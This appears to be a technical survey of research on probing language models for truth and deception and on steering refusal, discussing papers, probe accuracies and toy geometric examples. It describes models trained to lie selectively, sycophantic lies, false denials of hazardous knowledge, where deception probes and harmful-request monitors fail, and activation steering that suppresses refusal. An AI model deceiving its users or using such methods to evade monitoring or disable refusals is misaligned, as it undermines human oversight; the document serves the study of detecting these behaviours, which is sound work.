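Probes for honesty are ambiguous in the same way as the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, because several properties can separate the training examples equally well.

### Four things a "truth probe" might read

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A user writing a quiz asks it for an incorrect answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", and it suggests Canberra. That answer is true, but the model represents it as false. The suggestion is not an attempt to deceive the user, who asked for a wrong answer.

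Probes for truth, for what the model represents as true, for deceptive intent and for the prescribed answer (the one the task calls for) should therefore respond differently to this reply. But when a well-informed model answers an ordinary question correctly, its answer is true, matches what it represents as true, involves no deceptive intent and is the prescribed one. Training examples like that can't show which property a probe has learned.

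In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) limited their study to simple factual statements whose truth or falsehood their models had very probably learned, so each statement's actual truth should match the model's representation of it. They did not study deception or compliance, such as following an instruction to answer incorrectly.

### A truth direction and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark studied three sizes of LLaMA-2. They read the activation at the full stop that ends each statement, because swapping activations there changed whether the model went on to label the statement true or false. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words, which have little in common with the number comparisons except that they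 too can be true or false.

The truth probes might have reflected how plausible the text was. For statements that place a city in a country, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest model gave the text. For negated city statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on sets like this, so the truth probes must have detected something more than plausibility.

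Marks and Tegmark also added the directions to activations, or subtracted them, while the model labelled translations as true or false. Their score is 0 if the intervention has no effect, and 1 if it makes the model label false statements true as confidently as it labels true statements true. With city statements as training data, the difference in means scored 0.77 on LLaMA-2-13B, and 0.90 for making the model label true statements false. Logistic regression scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well. The difference in means between probable and improbable text also did well, at 0.70 and 0.54, despite being a poor truth detector. Truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in the translations, so this experiment can't fully separate their effects.

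The probes also had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false city statements separated in one direction and their negated versions in the opposite one. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in layers after that. One explanation they offer is that the model encodes both truth and how closely two things are associated. Paris and France, for example, are closely associated whether the sentence contains "is in" or "is not in".

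Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed a repair with two directions, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, later tested. A general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements of either kind. A polarity direction, t_P, separates them one way in affirmative statements and the other way in negated ones. In simplified form, a statement's activation is

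h = τt_G + τpt_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. With t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), the four kinds of statement are:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

The difference in means for affirmative statements points along (1, 2). Used as a probe, it gives true negated statements a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and false ones a score of 3, so its AUROC on them is 0. If the training data include both affirmative and negated statements, the polarity components cancel, the difference in means points along (1, 0), and the probe classifies all four cases correctly. This probe is still linear and needs only one direction to read truth. The second direction explains what a probe picks up in addition to truth when its training data contain no negations.

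Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10, although it was almost perfect on new affirmative statements. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, and the affirmative probe worked on negations too. The toy model behaves the same way if t_P shrinks until it is shorter than t_G. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a temporary stage of the computation, not a general property of how models represent truth.

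Whether a probe handles negation therefore depends heavily on where in the model it is applied. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly conjectures that failure on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe, though it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. Marks and Tegmark's results on scale fit this conjecture. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in their 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in their largest model.

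In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible explanation for why a truth direction would form. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, because the accuracy of the earlier text helped it predict what came next. This is one way the direction can arise, and it suggests that a truth probe may partly measure how reliable the surrounding text is.

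### Statements that take several steps to check

Negation adds one step to judging whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require more steps but use the same facts about cities. For example, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" requires a count over five cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Performance started to fall with lists of three. The pattern was similar in arithmetic, where probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two and worse again on sums with three. Training on two operations did not prevent poor performance on three.

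The probes may have failed partly because the labels record whether a sum is correct, even when the model hasn't computed this. In that case, no probe, linear or nonlinear, could find the answer in its activations. The 0.82 shows that the model had computed something about the five-city lists, so the 0.57 is a real failure to transfer. But Poulis and colleagues didn't check what the models answered when asked, so the low scores on three-step sums could reflect either a limit of linear probes or answers the models never computed.

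Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without it. Yet the question improved transfer, with probes trained on one-step sums ranking every true factual statement above every false one, compared with an average AUROC of 0.96 without it. The question may have prompted the model to evaluate statements that it would otherwise only have read.

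### When the true answer is also the prescribed one

Truth probes could be used to monitor models that lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that honest examples do not determine what such a probe measures. This matters for the natural plan of training the probe while the model is behaving honestly and applying it when the model may not be.

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, so the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials. A probe trained only on ally trials to read the true bit is the same as one trained to read the prescribed answer, because the labels are identical.

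Consider seven rival trials, two with a prescribed answer of 1 and five with a prescribed answer of 0. They form ten pairs. Suppose that the probe scores the 1 above the 0 in nine of them, so that its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.9. A truth detector should have ranked all ten pairs the other way round. The probe did that once, so its AUROC for truth is 0.1. In general, on rival trials,

AUROC for truth = 1 − AUROC for the prescribed answer

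and this follows from the labels alone, whatever the model is doing inside.

The truth is still linearly readable on the trials where the probe's AUROC is 0.1, because reversing its scores on the same trials gives an AUROC of 0.9. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The reversed probe isn't much use as a monitor, though, because it would be wrong about allies.

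To get a probe that works on both ally and rival trials, Jayabahu trained one on the two together. One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned from rewards to lie on every rival trial. At its last layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 over three training runs, and the jointly trained probe had 1.000 in all three. The joint probe can't have computed the bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone. The bit is 1 if the answer is 1 and the user is an ally, or if the answer is 0 and the user is a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and role separates these cases from the rest. The layer must therefore have contained a separate linear trace of the bit.

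The joint probe had about twice as many training examples, and some of them were labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In another version of the game, where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the joint probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But when that experiment was repeated, the model lied to rivals only about 55% of the time, and three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed.

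Ally-trained probes sometimes read the truth rather than the prescribed answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, these probes read the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Training on honest data can produce a probe that reads either the truth or the prescribed answer, and which one it reads varies from model to model.

Retraining a probe for each condition can be similarly misleading. Jayabahu gave one model 14 different instructions about rivals without changing its weights. Probes retrained on the ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs for truth between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe from a reference instruction stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, though both had been perfect on ally trials. A fixed probe can also become unreliable,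 because the model's representations can shift during a conversation.

The user's role matters here in the same way that "not" did in the city statements. Training a probe on only one role, or on only affirmative or only negated statements, doesn't separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. Even a probe that reads the secret bit perfectly doesn't detect lies by itself. A monitor would have to compare the probe's reading with what the model said.

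### Lies that factual probes miss

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of truths on Llama-3.3-70B. They used statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic or within a work of fiction, along with descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two sets of lies. In one, the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies, because the user expected falsehoods.

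The second label is unusual but useful, because on this set a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 and a perfect detector of the expected answer would have an AUROC of 1. An AUROC near 0.5 fits neither kind of detector.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did almost as well on each as a probe trained for that dataset. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one kind of lie fails to find them. The result shows that one linear readout can cover all these datasets. But in one of them the labels contradict literal truth, so the readout can't be measuring literal truth. It may measure something closer to honesty in context, or it may combine several signals that happen to cover the training data. Steering with a general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers.

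They also found that chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies, told to agree with the user, differently from other falsehoods. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

Ordinary cosine similarity between probes predicted only moderately well which would transfer to which (R² = 0.56, where 1 is a perfect fit). A version weighted by how the test activations vary reached 0.98:

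cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 100 and the second only 0.01, the weighted cosine is 0.998, because the number on which the probes disagree barely varies. This is good evidence against reading much into a low cosine between two truth directions. The weighted cosine is less impressive as a predictor of how well a probe does, because it is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained for that data and is nearly perfect, another whose scores correlate strongly with it must do well too.

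It is also hard to count the directions that encode truth or deception. Ying and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. Each of the first five directions worked on every kind of truth and lie they tested. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure in *Caught in the Act* and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model.

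These numbers needn't match the number of separate signals in the model. Suppose truth shifts activations by (1, 0) and unrelated variation runs along (1, 1). The best probe then has weights (1, −1), which cancel the variation. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0.5, 0.5) of the truth signal, which a second probe can detect if the unrelated variation isn't too large, even though the model had only one truth direction.

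### Matching a probe to a type of deception

Researchers often train probes to detect deceptive intent directly by using a pair of contrasting instructions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same factual statement as its reply to each instruction. They trained the probe to distinguish the two instructions. The training data excluded the last five tokens of each reply, which usually determine whether the statement is true. Because the statements were identical, their truth can't have separated the two groups. Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes on strategic deception that they had not been trained on, so something they learned from a very artificial contrast carried over to more realistic cases.

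The label is still the instruction and not the lie. Jayabahu works out how often the two agree when half of the trials use each instruction:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, for an agreement of 78.5%. A model that always obeys has an agreement of 100%, and then nothing in the data distinguishes a lie detector from an instruction detector. In a control experiment, the replies stated no value at all, so none of them could be a lie. Probes could still tell the instructions apart, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings.

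In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, training facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

They then wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing, white lies and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

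| Probe | AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 on average |
| Best matched probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on the dataset itself | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

The best universal probe gained only 0.032, and matching could gain up to 0.108. The second figure is a ceiling because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on the same data they used to report its score. Picking the best of 16 probes would raise the score somewhat even if all 16 were equally good. Matching still seems to help, though not reliably. When they chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial data where they knew the type of deception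 beforehand, the matched probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and was among the top three in 8.

The bottom row shows that almost every dataset contained a direction that separated honest from deceptive replies nearly perfectly, and that a linear probe could find it when the training data came from the same source as the test data. Some of these probes may have relied on quirks of the dataset. Still, the weak results for the default pair seem to come largely from training on the wrong contrast, so they are little evidence about whether deception is linearly readable.

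Natarajan and colleagues infer from the 70.6% that instruction-pair probes detect intent rather than content. I would expect the same figure if the probes detected only the instruction, since the labels record which instruction was given and the facts appear equally under both instructions. One of their examples suggests the prescribed-answer problem instead. They gave the model the role of a company spokesperson who should protect the firm's reputation, even by leaving things out, but it told the truth. The default probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the default probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

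### Whether non-linear probes help

If lies formed a curved pattern in activation space, a more flexible probe should catch lies that a linear one misses. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the usual logistic regression with a version of the truth-and-polarity repair and with a polynomial probe, which can also use products of pairs of activation values. A product term lets a probe solve the four-point problem, which no linear probe can solve. They trained the probes on general examples of deception and tested them on four other kinds. The table shows AUROCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through each model.

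| What the model lied about | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B: linear, two-dimensional, polynomial | Gemma-2-27B: linear, two-dimensional, polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game of persuading the user | 0.84, 0.80, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.66, 0.69 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56, 0.61, 0.38 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.48 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31, 0.32, 0.38 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.51 |
| Whether it knew how to do something hazardous | 0.13, 0.15, 0.12 | 0.35, 0.38, 0.54 |

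More flexible probes did not consistently score higher. Averaged over all the settings tested, including a shallower layer of Mistral and sparse autoencoder features on Gemma, the linear, two-dimensional and polynomial probes scored 0.47, 0.48 and 0.42 on Mistral and 0.49, 0.49 and 0.54 on Gemma. Most of the polynomial probe's advantage on Gemma comes from the bottom row, where the score rose from below chance, meaning replies were ranked backwards, to roughly chance. The two models' probes were also trained on different data (fabrications for Mistral, a mixture of lies for Gemma), so the difference between models is hard to interpret.

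The right training data made much more difference. Moustafa and colleagues asked each model whether its last reply had been deceptive, supplied "No" as the answer, and trained a linear probe on the activations at that answer, using half of each test set. The probe averaged 0.93 on the other half for Mistral and 0.77 for Gemma. The comparison isn't clean, because this probe also used a different token, but the result shows that a linear boundary was available in most of the cases where both kinds of transferred probe failed.

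The 0.13 in the bottom row is too far below chance to be an accident, and reversing the probe would give 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that models represent false denials of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. But such denials also resemble the cautious replies that safety training encourages, so a probe that had partly learned to recognise appropriate answers would score them as honest.

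They also trained linear probes separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and found no consistent ranking. Probes trained on omissions did best on average at the shallower layer, while probes trained on exaggerations did best at the deeper layer. Probes trained on a mixture of all three were not the best on any test set. They didn't repeat this with the non-linear probes, so it is unknown whether a curved boundary would help with one particular type of lie. They also didn't run significance tests, and many of the differences are small.

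### Where linear probes detect well

Some linear probes have nonetheless detected deception accurately. Boxo and colleagues trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80% in those with more than 7 billion, and above 90% in versions trained to reason step by step.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini. When its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of transcripts containing falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A detector can rank examples almost perfectly and still miss most cases when false alarms have to be rare. Because the false-alarm rate is per turn, a harmless transcript of 20 turns would set off an alarm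 about a third of the time at the 2% threshold if errors were independent.

The activations in *AgentDecept* came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read Gemini's transcripts. They can reflect Gemini's intentions only as far as the text reveals them. The probe is therefore a good detector of text that describes falsification, which is useful for an audit, but it is not evidence that Gemini has a deception direction.

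Probes for harmful requests avoid some of these difficulties, because the label depends on what the user wrote and not on the model's beliefs or motives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The tests below used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the bottom row gives results for the same model reading each prompt and classifying it in words.

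| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attack requests missed | Long attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Non-linear probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
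| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

On short prompts, the plain linear probe caught about 86% of attack requests and flagged about 11% of harmless questions that security experts had chosen because they resembled attacks. The probe must therefore have detected more than the topic. It was somewhat less accurate than the non-linear probe but required far less compute than running a second language model.

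The averaging probe missed nearly every attack request in a long prompt because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. These prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens on average, most of them harmless code. If 1,000 harmful tokens each score 10 and 899,000 harmless ones each score −0.1, the average is about −0.09, which is below a threshold of zero. The probe in the second row uses the same kind of linear score for each token but takes the highest running average, and it missed only 1.73% of these requests. So the direction still responded to the harmful passage, and the averaging probe failed because of how it combined the token scores. However, the second probe raised many more false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

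The non-linear probe did better by passing each activation through a small network, weighting tokens by relevance and taking the highest score over short windows. Because it changed both how each token is scored and how the scores are combined, the comparison doesn't show that harm itself is represented non-linearly.

Even a false-alarm rate of about 1% is a problem at scale. Among a million ordinary prompts and 1,000 attack requests, the plain linear probe would raise about 10,500 false alarms and catch 863 attacks, so only one flag in 13 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested the probe as a first filter, with a Gemini model deciding the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower estimated error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

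*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used linear probes to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied a stricter false-alarm rate, setting the threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. At that setting, the probes were competitive with separate language models fine-tuned for the job. They also need very little computation, about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer.

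That probe takes activations from every layer at once, and it performed worse when given fewer layers. It is still linear, but it computes a weighted sum of 188,416 numbers. Much of its success may depend on combining information from different layers, so the result is stronger evidence that harm is linearly readable than that a single direction in the residual stream represents it.

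## Curved, conditional and changing representations

A linear probe has a flat decision boundary even if it reads every layer. When one direction misses something, the model may be using several directions, so a weaker linear account could still hold. To show that a representation is curved or conditional, researchers need a non-linear method that outperforms a linear method with the same freedom to fit the data.

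### What a linear method cannot do

Take again the toy model that refuses requests at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and answers those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the exclusive-or problem. The two groups have the same average, and no linear probe can separate them. To flag both refused points, a probe would need

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

and adding these gives b > 0. To leave both answered points unflagged, it would need

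w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

which gives b < 0. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 at both refused points and −1 at both answered ones, so it separates the groups perfectly.

Having several directions in a flat space doesn't create this problem. If harmful requests lie at (4, 0) or (0, 4) and harmless ones at (0, 0), each kind of harm has its own direction, but the sum of the coordinates still separates harmful from harmless. Concept cones are also sets of directions in a flat space, so finding a cone is not evidence of curvature.

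In the exclusive-or problem, any fixed steering vector fails on some inputs. Adding (−2, 0) turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1), which the model answers, but it also turns (1, −1) into (−1, −1), which the model refuses. Tan and colleagues found many inputs that steering moved the wrong way. Braun infers that the behaviours behind such failures often have non-linear representations, but this was not tested directly. A dataset that mixes two linear behaviours with opposing directions would cause the same failures.

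Ablation can work even in this case. Removing the first coordinate makes the product zero at all four points, which erases the difference between the groups. Stopping a behaviour by ablating one direction therefore does not prove that the model represents it linearly. The groups may also be linearly inseparable only at some layers. If a later layer computes the product and writes it to a third coordinate, a linear probe on that coordinate separates the groups perfectly from then on.

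### Maps of harmful and harmless requests

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is non-linear. They recorded the activations of six models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions, then compressed the activations with three methods. Principal component analysis is linear and keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are non-linear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

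The measure of separation is 0 when the two groups overlap completely and about −1 when they form tight clusters far apart. At each model's best layer, the linear method scored between −0.40 and −0.51, t-SNE between −0.60 and −0.73, and UMAP between −0.65 and −0.89.

This measure rewards compact clusters, but groups can be separable without being compact. Suppose the harmful requests are at (10, 1) and (−10, 1) and the harmless ones at (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The second coordinate separates them perfectly, but the score is about −0.15 because each group is spread out. Principal component analysis would also rank the first coordinate above the second, even though the first doesn't distinguish the groups, because the method does not use the labels. t-SNE and UMAP tend to tighten clusters, so they can improve the score whether or not the original boundary was curved.

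Hildebrandt and colleagues did not train a linear probe on the labels, though that would have been a fair control. They also found sub-clusters among the harmful instructions, but these could equally well be several kinds of harm along several directions. Their labels record whether a request was harmful, not whether the model refused it, and they did not intervene on the activations.

### Steering along a curve

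Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) did intervene on activations in *Curveball Steering*, using a polynomial kernel, which in effect adds products of activation values as extra coordinates. In the exclusive-or problem, one of these would be the product of the two original coordinates, and the two groups would have different averages along it. The method takes a straight step in the enlarged space and converts the result back into an ordinary activation, so the activation follows a curved path.

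They compared this with adding a difference in means in two small models. The first four rows of the table show the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The remaining rows show the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

| Target | Phi-3.5-mini: straight, curved | Llama-3.2-1B: straight, curved |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1, 93.4 | 21, 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9, 14.9 | 16, 47 |
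| Self-awareness | 0.6, 25.4 | 14, 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3, 6.7 | 15, 28 |
| Excitement | 90, 90 | 41.4, 37.9 |
| Humour | 85, 75 | 54.9, 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61, 100 | 85.7, 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85, 100 | 15.4, 19.5 |

The curved method won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight on open-ended traits, with one tie. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering suggests. None of the comparisons involved refusal.

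With a kernel of degree one, the method reduces to adding a fixed vector, so the control removes the curvature, as it should, but also the ability to treat inputs differently. Raval and colleagues found that different clusters of corrigibility activations needed different steering vectors. A linear method that used a different vector for each cluster would test whether the curvature itself adds anything.

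The straight baseline may also have been badly set up for Phi's multiple-choice questions. It moved those answers by less than 3 points but changed the open-ended traits by 61 to 90 points in the same model.

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations, then divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They treated a ratio of 1 as flat and found many higher values. But their ratio depends on how the autoencoder scales distances, so a flat map that doubles every length would have a ratio of 2 everywhere.

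### A non-linear edit with a linear control

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) comes closest to a matched test on refusal. Kim trained an invertible neural network that expresses an activation in new coordinates, changes one of them and converts the result back, then repeated the training with the network restricted to a linear map. Kim scored how fully the replies complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. The non-linear version scored 0.81 on Llama-3-8B and 0.76 on Qwen2.5-7B, and the linear version scored 0.01 and 0.07.

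The two versions had the same objective and each changed one coordinate, but this restricts the linear version much more. In effect, all it can do is

h' = h + (m − w · h)u

where w reads the coordinate, m is its new value and u is a fixed vector. It can push different activations by different amounts, but always along the same line. The non-linear version can push each activation in its own direction. The result is good evidence that one line was not enough at the place where Kim intervened. It doesn't show that the representation is curved, because a linear map that changed several coordinates might have worked too.

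Standard linear methods reached comparable scores on the same models by editing activations in many more places. Kim reports that the non-linear edit was over 100 times smaller in total and takes this as a sign of precision. But the total sums the changes at every edited place, and the non-linear total is smaller because that method edits fewer places. On Llama, the non-linear method changed its single activation by 3.5, while adding the difference in means changed each activation by about 3.2 on average.

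Kim also trained the network to move later activations along ordinary differences in means. The experiment therefore shows that a non-linear change in a middle layer can produce the desired linear changes in later layers. Because the layers in between are non-linear, this result is compatible with a refusal signal that becomes linear later, like the product in the third coordinate.

### Rotation is a linear operation

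In August 2026, Bunin and colleagues compared their learned rotations with three other steering methods, including the optimised refusal direction of Wollschläger and colleagues. Two judge models classified the replies. The table shows one judge's results for the better-scoring version of the rotation.

| Model | Unsafe replies, unmodified | Weakening refusal: direction, rotation | Strengthening refusal: direction, rotation |
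|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 52% | 84%, 90% | 2%, 1% |
| Falcon3-7B-Base | 73% | 76%, 92% | 69%, 20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-EASE | 0% | 0%, 89% | No room to improve |

The last model is strongly aligned, and none of the three other methods produced an unsafe reply from it. The particular directions the researchers tried clearly failed on this model.

A rotation is a linear map, since rotating the sum of two activations gives the same result as rotating each and then adding. Unlike adding a fixed vector, it can move different activations in different directions. A quarter turn, for example, sends (x, y) to (−y, x), which exactly swaps the two groups in the exclusive-or problem, and no fixed shift can do that. A linear operation can therefore completely control a behaviour that no linear probe can read, so successful rotation steering is not evidence of curvature.

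The comparison was also uneven. The rotation acted in a 35-dimensional subspace and, by the paper's formula, had 125,405 adjustable parameters per layer, compared with 3,584 for a single vector. Bunin and colleagues checked whether editing more layers explained the rotation's advantage. They found that extra layers gave the optimised direction almost no benefit, but they did not test it with extra dimensions.

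They also varied the size of the rotated subspace on the DeepSeek model. On a judge's scale from 1 to 4, where higher means less safe, the unmodified model scored 2.62. Rotating in two dimensions gave 2.58, while 20 dimensions gave 3.67, with no further increase up to 300. The optimised direction scored 3.55 with only one dimension, so these results don't show that refusal has about 20 dimensions. A rotation must preserve an activation's length, so it may need more dimensions to produce the same effect.

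### One signal that overrides another

A conditional structure can consist entirely of ordinary directions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that steering a model towards a compliant persona suppressed refusal in the late layers. Restoring the refusal signal in those layers or ablating the persona signal brought refusals back, but restoring the refusal signal at an earlier layer did not.

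The persona signal might subtract from the refusal signal or switch it off. If r is the strength of the refusal signal and p that of the persona signal, subtraction leaves r − p and switching leaves r(1 − p). With r = 3 and p = 1, subtraction leaves 2 and switching leaves 0. Subtraction is linear, so a strong enough early refusal signal would survive it, whereas a signal of any strength would be lost if it were switched off completely. Restoring the early signal at several strengths could distinguish the two.

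### When a model reads its own reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which then becomes part of their input. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied how the chain of thought affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model with a difference-in-means direction on 100 harmful instructions that it always refused.

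| Steering | Written reasoning | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Regenerated under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

With the original reasoning held fixed, a direction computed at the end of the reasoning did little better, at 43%. The effect of a direction therefore depends on what the model has already written. A probe applied only to the request has the same limitation, because the model has not yet written the reasoning that will influence its answer.

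Steering and the altered reasoning also reinforced each other. Steering alone reversed 39 refusals and the altered reasoning alone reversed 48, so at most 87 refusals could be reversed with just one of them. Using both reversed 94. If these figures come from the same layer, which the paper doesn't make clear, at least seven refusals required both.

Yang and colleagues infer from the 70% that the original reasoning actively supports refusal. This is plausible, but they don't report how often the unsteered model refuses without reasoning. A model trained to reason first might refuse less often when its reasoning is missing, even if nobody steers it. They tested only one model and acknowledge that they have not shown which parts of the reasoning cause the refusals.

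The 94% figure supports the linear account, because one direction reversed nearly every refusal when the model was free to write its own reasoning, much as in ordinary chat models. Part of the effect came through the written reasoning, but steering required neither a curved path nor a second direction. The result also counts against one explanation of Winninger's low figures for larger Qwen3 models, that reasoning gives a model more chances to return to refusal. Here, reasoning written under steering made the intervention stronger.

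These percentages depend on an imperfect judge, which was 86% accurate on 50 replies the researchers had labelled by hand. Searching for stock phrases, as Arditi and colleagues had done, found only 36% of the refusals, so that method may be unsuitable for reasoning models.

A much larger model gave a less favourable result. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) identifies three directions in GPT-OSS-120B, one for harmfulness, one for refusal and one for a mismatch between the request and the model's reasoning. The refusal direction separated the examples best but was "causally brittle", and steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly. The mismatch direction affected whether the model acted on its reasoning or doubted it. The study rejects the idea that one of these directions explains refusal without the others, although all three are still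 linear.

### Directions that change during a conversation

Even without written reasoning, earlier turns can change what a direction appears to mean. In the main experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B read scripted conversations as though it had written one side of them. At several points, the researchers used their factuality probe to score both answers to each yes/no question. For each question, they calculated

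margin = score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer

and added up the results. If the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the margin is 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it is −2, and the probe ranks the answers backwards.

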